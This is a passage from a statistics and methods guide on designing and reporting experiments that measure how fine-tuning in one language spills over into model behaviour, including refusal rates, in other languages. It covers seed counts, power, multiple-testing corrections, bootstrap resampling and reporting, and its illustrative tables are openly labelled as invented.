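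Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, checked how reliable standard statistical tests are on real reinforcement learning results. In one comparison, two groups of five seeds differed significantly (p = 0.031) even though both ran the same program. Colas and colleagues also repeatedly drew two groups from 42 runs of a single algorithm. The t-test gave a false positive somewhat more often than the intended 5% of the time, possibly because the scores clustered around two values. They therefore recommend a threshold stricter than 5%.

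### How many runs to plan

To plan an experiment, researchers choose the smallest effect they want to detect, Δ, and the power they want. For a comparison of two recipes with the same seed spread σ, Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the approximate number of runs per recipe as

n ≥ 2 · ((1.96 + z) · σ/Δ)²

The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level. The value of z is 0.84 for a power of 80% and 1.28 for 90%. With their estimated spread of 4.4 points, the formula gives:

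| Difference to detect | Runs per recipe at 80% power | At 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 points | 8 | 11 |
| 3.2 points | 30 | 40 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos's figures of about 11 and 40 runs therefore correspond to 90% power. Both figures are uncertain, because three runs only narrow the spread to between 2.3 and 27.7 points. Detecting an effect of 6.3 points would take 3 runs per recipe if the spread is 2.3 points, and about 400 if it is 27.7.

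Testing whether a single spill differs from zero takes fewer runs, because every seed starts from the same model and there is no second recipe, so the factor of 2 disappears. When the spread is estimated from the same runs, 90% power requires about 44 seeds if the true effect is half the seed spread, 13 if it equals the spread, and 5 if it is twice the spread. If the question is about the content of the data, the control runs are a second recipe and the factor of 2 returns.

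Using the same seeds for the main runs and the control runs, which Sellam and colleagues call a paired design, can reduce the number of runs needed. If both sets of runs have standard deviation σ and their results have correlation ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would therefore halve the number of runs, and a correlation of zero would not reduce it.

Researchers usually have to estimate the spread from a pilot, a small preliminary experiment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten seeds and recommends estimating the standard deviation of the paired difference directly. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20. Small pilots tend to underestimate the spread, and the required number of runs grows with the square of the spread. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a pilot of five runs that underestimated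 the spread by 40% would lead researchers to plan 7 runs when they needed 17.

### Testing many language pairs at once

A spill matrix for nine languages has 9 × 8 = 72 directed pairs. Suppose fine-tuning has no effect in any of them and a rise and a fall are equally likely. With six seeds, each pair has a 1 in 32 (3.1%) chance that all six seeds agree on the sign, so about two pairs (72/32 = 2.25) will look significant by chance. A researcher who reports only the most striking pairs may be reporting these chance results.

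The cells in one row also share the same trained models, so an unusual run on English data can shift the Hindi, Greek and Irish results together. This doesn't change the expected number of false results, but it can group them in ways that look like a pattern.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 72 cells, the p-value has to be below 0.05/72 ≈ 0.0007. Eleven agreeing seeds give 0.00098, so the sign test needs 12. Each training run fills a whole row, so the nine rows need 9 × 12 = 108 runs. The t-interval can exclude zero with fewer seeds if the effect is large. With six seeds, the average change has to exceed about 3 sample standard deviations, compared with 1.05 without the correction.

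*Probe with Participation Trophies* uses Holm's method, which is less strict after the first success. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/72, the next with 0.05/71, and so on, stopping at the first failure. With 11 seeds this would not help a sign test, because even cells where every seed gives the same sign fail at the first step.

Researchers can reduce the penalty by deciding before the experiment which cells matter. Nine agreeing seeds are enough for a single row of eight targets, and six are enough for a single pair. If researchers choose the pair after seeing the results, they have in effect tested all 72 pairs, and the full penalty applies.

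Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, warn against relying mechanically on corrections for multiple tests, because they make real effects easier to miss. Their comparison of English and Spanish models would have required six t-tests. Without correction, the chance of at least one false positive would have been about 27%, and each test would have been too weak to detect even large effects.

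They instead fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that analyses all the results together and accounts for some of them coming from the same trained model. Applied to a spill matrix, such a model could estimate the average effect of each source and each target, and how far particular pairs deviate from what those averages predict.

Pooling also gives a better estimate of the seed spread. With one target language and eight sources at three seeds each, the 24 runs together estimate the spread much better than three runs can, provided all sources have the same spread. For its sign to be established, the average change in a cell then has to exceed only about 1.2 standard deviations instead of 2.5, before correction for multiple tests. A source language that sometimes produces failed runs would violate the equal-spread assumption, and this gain depends on it.

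### Testing whether the two directions differ

An asymmetry claim is about the difference between two spills, D = S(A→B) − S(B→A), so researchers have to test D itself. If the two sets of runs are independent, its standard error is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the sample standard deviations in the two directions and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. Welch's t-test uses this formula and does not require equal spreads. Separate tests of the two spills can give the wrong impression, as in these invented results with ten seeds in each direction:

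| English to Hindi (95% interval) | Hindi to English (95% interval) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (0.2 to 3.8) | 1.2 (−0.6 to 3.0) | 0.8 (−1.6 to 3.2) |
| 5.0 (3.2 to 6.8) | 2.4 (0.6 to 4.2) | 2.6 (0.2 to 5.0) |

In the upper row, only the spill from English to Hindi is significant, but there is no good evidence that the two directions differ. In the lower row, both spills are positive and their intervals overlap, yet the difference is significant. Separate tests are enough to show a difference if one spill is significantly positive and the other significantly negative.

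Because both spills vary between seeds, detecting an asymmetry takes about twice as many runs in each direction as detecting a single spill of the same size, or four times as many in total. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found a median difference of 0.35 points between directions, averaged over models and tests. If a single model had a spread of 1 point across seeds in each direction, detecting a difference of that size with 90% power would take about 170 runs per direction.

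## How to design and report a spill experiment

Few researchers have the budget to train with enough seeds for every cell of a large spill matrix. A smaller experiment can still determine the sign of the spill for a few directed language pairs if the researchers choose those pairs in advance and devote their training runs to them.

### Choosing the pairs and the test

Suppose a company fine-tunes chatbots in English and in Hindi, and its users write in English, Hindi and Arabic. It would not release a model if the training data had lowered the refusal rate by 5 points or more in any of these languages, so 5 points is the smallest effect that matters. Its researchers plan to measure spill in four directed pairs: English to Hindi, Hindi to English, English to Arabic, and Hindi to Arabic. They also plan to test whether spill from English to Hindi differs in size from spill from Hindi to English.

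The experimenters write down these five comparisons before training, which sets how many tests the correction must cover. Adding another target language would only require more testing, but adding another source language would require its own training runs.

The test must leave room for scores to rise or fall. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes how scores have approached the maximum on MGSM, a set of 250 English school mathematics problems that professional translators put into ten languages. An early large model averaged 55%, but recent models average more than 90%, so further training can add less than 10 points. Scores can also be too low. One of the two models that Kwon and colleagues trained scored only 10% to 14% on the harder problems even after training, which makes differences between training sets hard to detect.

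The number of prompts limits how small a change a single run can reveal. Khan and K S (2026) give a rule for this in *PolyRoute*, a test of how well models sort customer messages in twelve languages. Let d be the share of n items that only one of two models gets right. The smallest difference in accuracy that a paired test detects 80% of the time, at a significance level of 1%, is about

3.42 · √(d/n)

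A spill experiment compares the model before training with the model after it. With 26 messages in one language, and answers that differ between the two models on 25% of them (d = 25%), the smallest detectable change is 34 points. If training changes the answers to 20% of the company's prompts, detecting a 5-point change takes about 0.2 × (3.42/0.05)² ≈ 940 prompts per language, which is enough to support a claim about that checkpoint.

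### Preparing the training data

The English and Hindi training sets should contain the same examples in translation. But if the examples were originally in English, only the Hindi set has passed through a translator, which may have changed more than the language. Kwon and colleagues checked whether this explained Qwen's lower scores after training on Korean translations. They had the translation model, Gemini, rewrite the English solutions in English, and trained Qwen on those too. On the medium-difficulty problems, Qwen scored the same with the rewritten English as with the original. Gemini's rewriting therefore does not seem to explain the drop, although it may have had a modest effect, since the interval runs from −6 to 6 points.

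Researchers also have to check that the training data contains none of the target language. Khan and K S withheld Tamil, Bengali, Korean and Arabic from one of their training sets. But all their sets shared 2,818 examples, and 399 of these came from a multilingual batch that included just over 30 examples in each of the four languages. They therefore describe the result as reduced exposure, not transfer to unseen languages, and it would not count as spill.

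### Choosing checkpoints

The simplest rule for choosing a checkpoint is to keep the last one from each run, after a fixed number of steps, as Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) did for the fine-tuned models in *How I Aligned Your Model*. This rule uses no target-language data and works for both main and control runs.

Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2023) measured how much selection can matter in *One For All & All For One*. They fine-tuned XLM-R on English with 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size, using three seeds for each, and saved ten checkpoints per run. One task was to find names of people, places and organisations in non-English text.

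| How they chose the model | Score in the target languages |
|---|---|
| One random run, best checkpoint on English data | 41.1 |
| Best of ten runs on English data | 39.9 |
| Best of ten runs on target-language data | 49.9 |

Target-language test data should play no part in choosing among runs. Having more runs to choose from did not improve results in other languages when the choice was based on English scores, whereas basing it on target-language scores gave a result ten points higher. In a spill experiment, the bias from selecting by target-language scores could make a recipe with no average effect appear to have positive spill.

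### The pilot and the main runs

The pilot estimates how much results vary across seeds for each behaviour and target language, ideally using ten or more seeds. An estimate borrowed from another task may be far off. Khan and K S trained their best recipe with three seeds and got 96.6%, 96.9% and 95.7%, a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. But their task was to choose among three departments, and the scores are close to the maximum, so we can infer little from them about how much Hindi refusals would vary.

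The pilot can also reveal runs that fail outright, replies in the wrong language, and prompts that nearly every model refuses. If its results influence which pairs the researchers study next, the main experiment needs new seeds. Otherwise, the chance variation that made a pair look interesting also counts as evidence of spill in that pair.

In the main experiment, the researchers train on each source language with the same settings and pair each main run with a control run that uses the same seed. With six seeds, the company needs 2 languages × 2 kinds of run × 6 seeds = 24 runs. If the pilot shows that six seeds are too few to detect a 5-point effect, the researchers should increase the number before they look at any main-run results.

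### Resampling runs and prompts together

A two-level bootstrap estimates the combined uncertainty from the choice of seeds and the choice of prompts by drawing repeatedly from the data. It starts from a table with one row per run and one column per prompt. In this invented example, −100 means that the model refused a request before training and complied afterwards, and +100 means the reverse:

| Change in refusal, in points | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
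|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | −100 | 0 | 0 | −100 | −50 |
| Run 2 | 0 | 0 | −100 | 0 | −25 |
| Run 3 | −100 | 0 | +100 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated spill is the overall average, −25 points. The bootstrap then works as follows:

1. Draw three runs at random, allowing repeats, for example runs 1, 1 and 3.
2. Separately draw four prompts in the same way, for example prompts 1, 2, 2 and 4.
3. Average the cells where the drawn runs and prompts meet, counting repeats. Here the three rows average −50, −50 and −25, so the result is about −42.
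4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% interval.

Sellam and colleagues call their version of the bootstrap the Multi-Bootstrap. When an experiment compares two procedures with matched seeds, each draw uses the same seeds and test items for both. In a spill experiment, this keeps each main run together with its control run. If the seeds aren't matched, the bootstrap draws them separately for each procedure.

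Kwon and colleagues trained Qwen on either their mixed-language solutions or translated ones, then applied a two-level bootstrap to the advantage of mixed-language training on medium-difficulty problems. This compares results within one target language, so it doesn't measure spill, but the same statistics apply. They started with two seeds and later added two more. The last column is calculated from the other averages.

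| Advantage of mixed solutions, in points | First two seeds | All four seeds | 95% interval, all four | Two new seeds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 15.2 | 9.8 | 1.4 to 18.2 | 4.4 |
| Chinese | 9.2 | 5.8 | −1.4 to 13.4 | 2.4 |

The mixed solutions did better with all four seeds in both languages, but their advantage with the new seeds was less than a third of the original. Some shrinkage was likely because the Korean gap was the largest in the study, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large. The original intervals, which resampled the test problems but not the seeds, had excluded zero in both languages.

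The four-seed interval for Korean runs from 1 to 18 points, so it supports a claim that the effect is positive but almost no claim about its size. For Chinese, the sign is unresolved, and there is no basis for saying that the effect is larger in Korean. Four seeds that agree in sign are also too few for a sign test to reach significance (p = 0.125).

The Chinese interval includes zero even though all four seeds gave a positive result. If the bootstrap keeps runs with the same seed together, resampling only the seeds would always give a positive average, so some of the uncertainty that takes the interval below zero must come from the test, which had only 125 problems. A larger test and more seeds would both help to determine whether the effect is positive.

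The same reasoning shows that bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few seeds. If two seeds give effects with the same sign, resampling only the seeds always gives an interval that excludes zero, even though two runs would agree in sign half the time by chance if there were no effect. Four seeds are better but still too few. If their sample standard deviation is s, the bootstrap interval for the seeds alone extends about 0.85s on either side of the average, while the t-interval extends 1.59s. The Korean result is therefore less certain than its interval suggests. Researchers with only a few seeds should also report the t-interval over runs.

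### Translations of one prompt are not independent

Resampling prompts one at a time is wrong when a test contains the same prompt in several languages. A model that refuses a request in German will often refuse its Dutch translation too. MGSM has 2,500 translated problems, but only 250 different ones. If each family consists of k versions of one prompt, and the results within a family have correlation ρ, then N prompts are worth only

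N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For example, 440 requests in eight target languages make 3,520 prompts. With a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as about 780 independent prompts, and no number of further languages could raise this above 880.

Neuwinger and colleagues deal with this problem in a dataset of more than 216,000 prompts in 60 languages. They took 200 harmful English requests, replaced the dangerous phrases with labelled gaps, translated the remaining sentences and filled the gaps with new terms, some of them specific to a local culture. They also added paraphrases and harmless counterparts. All versions of one request share its content, so when their bootstrap draws a request, it includes every translation, paraphrase and filling of that request.

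Olmo-3.1-32B, one of the models tested, fulfilled 13.7% of the translated harmful requests, with an interval from 12.2% to 15.2%. Even with just one prompt per request and language, treating all 12,000 prompts as independent would have given an interval of about 13.1% to 14.3%, less than half as wide.

For a single target language with one version of each prompt, every family has one member, so ordinary resampling is correct. Resampling by family matters when researchers average over several target languages or compare two directions. In a comparison of directions, it can narrow the interval. If a request is easy to refuse in both English and Hindi, that affects both spills, and much of the effect cancels in the difference. A bootstrap that draws the English and Hindi versions together preserves this cancellation.

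Resampling request families does not capture variation between seeds. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several models on their safety data, using one fixed seed throughout. In Apertus-8B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 10.3% (interval 8.6–12.3%) to 3.0% (2.4–3.8%). These intervals reflect only uncertainty from the choice of requests, so they support a claim about the checkpoints tested.

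### Seed variation as a yardstick

Some measures of change, such as the share of answers that differ between two models, have no sign. Two runs of the same recipe will differ on some prompts, so a value above zero does not show that the training language had any effect. The natural baseline is the difference between runs that vary only in their seed.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) used this yardstick in *Double Trouble*, a study of whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English. They trained 40 small models from scratch, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight further languages. They then compared where the models placed 1,000 English concepts between pairs of opposites, such as where "wedding dress" falls between red and white. Their measure is

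excess = distance(English-only, bilingual) − average distance(English-only, English-only with another seed)

The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons. When both models had seen the same English documents for the same number of steps, the median excess was 0.16, while the average distance between two English-only models was 2.26. Adding a language therefore increased the distance by only about 7% over what a new seed produced. When the models had the same total amount of training, so that the bilingual ones saw less English, the excess was 0.53 over an English-only distance of 3.20, or about 17%. Without the distance between English-only models for comparison, readers could have mistaken the whole distance for an effect of the second language.

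The reference value is uncertain because it rests on three pairs of English-only models at each training length. In the shorter setting, the distances for these pairs have a standard deviation of 0.18, more than the median excess of 0.16. Comparisons at the same training length also share one reference value. If that value is too low by chance, all of them look too positive, so 32 agreeing results are weaker evidence than 32 independent ones. Each bilingual condition has only one seed. Mukherjee and colleagues also studied internal representations after original training, not the behaviour of fine-tuned models.

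A spill experiment can compare control runs that differ only in seed to measure how often the seed alone changes answers. Suppose two such runs give different answers to 12% of Hindi prompts on average, and a main run and a control run with different seeds give different answers to 15%. Only the extra 3 percentage points are evidence that the content of the English data changed more Hindi answers than the seed alone would.

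### Averaging checkpoints or runs

Researchers can also reduce the variation in results by averaging the weights of several trained models into one. In experiments by Schmidt and colleagues, single runs scored 41.1 on average at finding names in other languages, with a standard deviation of 3.0. Averaging the weights of ten runs raised the average score to 46.2 and cut the standard deviation to 0.6. The true spread is probably larger than 0.6, because the averaged models all drew on the same pool of 63 runs and shared some of them.

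But the result then describes the averaged model, which can behave differently from the individual runs. In the earlier two-weight example of underspecified training, the Hindi loss was 4 before training. The two runs ended with Hindi losses of 0 and 16, an average of 8, so English training harmed Hindi on average. The model with their averaged weights had a Hindi loss of 4, the same as before training, so it showed no spill.

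With LoRA, the result also depends on whether researchers average the products BA or average B and A separately. If B and A are both 1 in one run and both −1 in another, BA is 1 in each run. Averaging the products gives 1, but averaging B and A separately gives 0 for both, which removes everything the models learned.

Supporting a claim about how a training recipe affects averaged models requires several averaged models, each built from different runs. Ten runs give two independent averages of five runs each, so averaging does not reduce the amount of training needed.

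### When the model is expensive to train

Researchers who study large models may be unable to afford many training runs. Those who can afford only one should limit themselves to a checkpoint claim, because a high cost does not make one run more informative. Cost is a constraint even for small models. Kwon and colleagues, whose models had about 4 billion weights, cite it as the reason they studied only two models and three languages, and they added seeds for only one model in two of the languages.

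With a budget of a few dozen runs, fewer source languages and more seeds usually support claims about sign better. Twenty-four runs could cover eight source languages with three seeds each and no controls, but then no directed pair could pass a sign test. The same 24 runs cover the company's plan, which has two source languages, six seeds and a full set of controls.

Smaller models are useful for pilots because they can reveal faulty prompts and translations with little compute. But they are poor predictors of the sign of spill in a larger model, or of its seed spread. The sign differed between the two Gemma models in the benign fine-tuning study, and seed spread differed tenfold between Jordan's two BERT models.

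Pooling makes better use of existing runs, but the benefit depends on what researchers pool. Khan and K S combined languages with related writing systems, which raised the test messages from 26 for Bengali to 81 for Bengali, Hindi and Tamil together. By their formula, this cuts the smallest detectable difference from 34 to 19 points when the models disagree on 25% of items. It adds test items but no seeds, because the same trained models answer all the messages. Pooling over source languages does add independent runs. Either way, the result describes the group average, and a single language may behave differently.

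Another option is to train several models once each. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned four models, already trained as assistants, on largely the same safety data. The rate of harmful answers fell by 7.3, 17.2 and 14.2 points in three of them and rose by 0.7 points in the fourth, which had started at only 2.3%. Most of this change is a direct effect rather than spill, because the data covered 44 languages. The average change is −9.5 points, but if the four models are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval runs from about −22 to 3. The results therefore don't establish whether this training lowers or raises the rate in models generally.

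### What to publish

Researchers should publish the score of every run, including failed ones. One of the 63 runs by Schmidt and colleagues matched a well-known published result on XNLI and scored about a point higher than all the others. A paper that reported only this run would have set a standard that other researchers could rarely reproduce.

Researchers should also label their intervals. Under the author checklist in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), they should state which sources of variation their error bars cover, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. The checklist also includes a warning against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

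If a model judged the replies, a second judge should score a sample of them. Neuwinger and colleagues rescored 5,000 replies with new judges. The judges agreed only moderately on which replies were harmful, mostly because the original judge was stricter. All of them still found that the full safety training reduced harmful answers in the two model families checked, but the size of the reduction depended more on the judge. It was 8 to 14 points with the original judge and 7 to 17 with the new ones.

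The table below uses invented numbers to show how the company could report its results. Each value is the change in refusal rate in a main run minus the change in the control run with the same seed. The intervals are t-intervals over the six runs, set at 99% by the Bonferroni correction for five planned comparisons. The verdict is positive if the whole interval is above zero, negative if the whole interval is below zero, and otherwise unresolved.

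| Invented results | Seeds 1 to 6, in points | Mean | 99% interval | Agreeing signs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi | −7.1, −3.9, −9.4, −5.2, −6.6, −4.8 | −6.2 | −9.4 to −2.9 | 6 of 6 | Negative |
| Hindi to English | −2.1, +0.6, −1.4, −3.0, +1.2, −0.7 | −0.9 | −3.5 to 1.7 | 4 of 6 | Unresolved |
| English to Arabic | +3.8, +2.9, +4.6, +3.5, −0.2, +3.6 | +3.0 | 0.3 to 5.8 | 5 of 6 | Positive |
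| Hindi to Arabic | +0.3, +0.5, +0.2, +0.6, +0.4, +9.0 | +1.8 | −4.0 to 7.6 | 6 of 6 | Unresolved |

The fifth comparison is between the two directions for English and Hindi. English training lowers Hindi refusals more than Hindi training lowers English ones, with a difference of −5.3 points (99% interval −8.6 to −1.9).

In the last row of the table, all six runs went up, but five rose by about half a point and one by 9, so the average depends mostly on a single run. Readers need the individual values to see this, because the mean and interval don't show it, and the signs alone could make the effect look established.

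For Hindi to English, the interval rules out a fall of 5 points, the smallest effect that matters to the company, but not a fall of 3 points. For English to Hindi, a fall is clear, but its true size could be smaller or larger than 5 points.

These conclusions apply only to the prompts the company used. If the choice of prompts adds a standard error of 1.4 points, an interval that allows for this would still be entirely negative for English to Hindi but would include zero for English to Arabic. The company could then say that its English data raised refusals on these Arabic prompts, but not whether it raises or lowers them on Arabic prompts in general.
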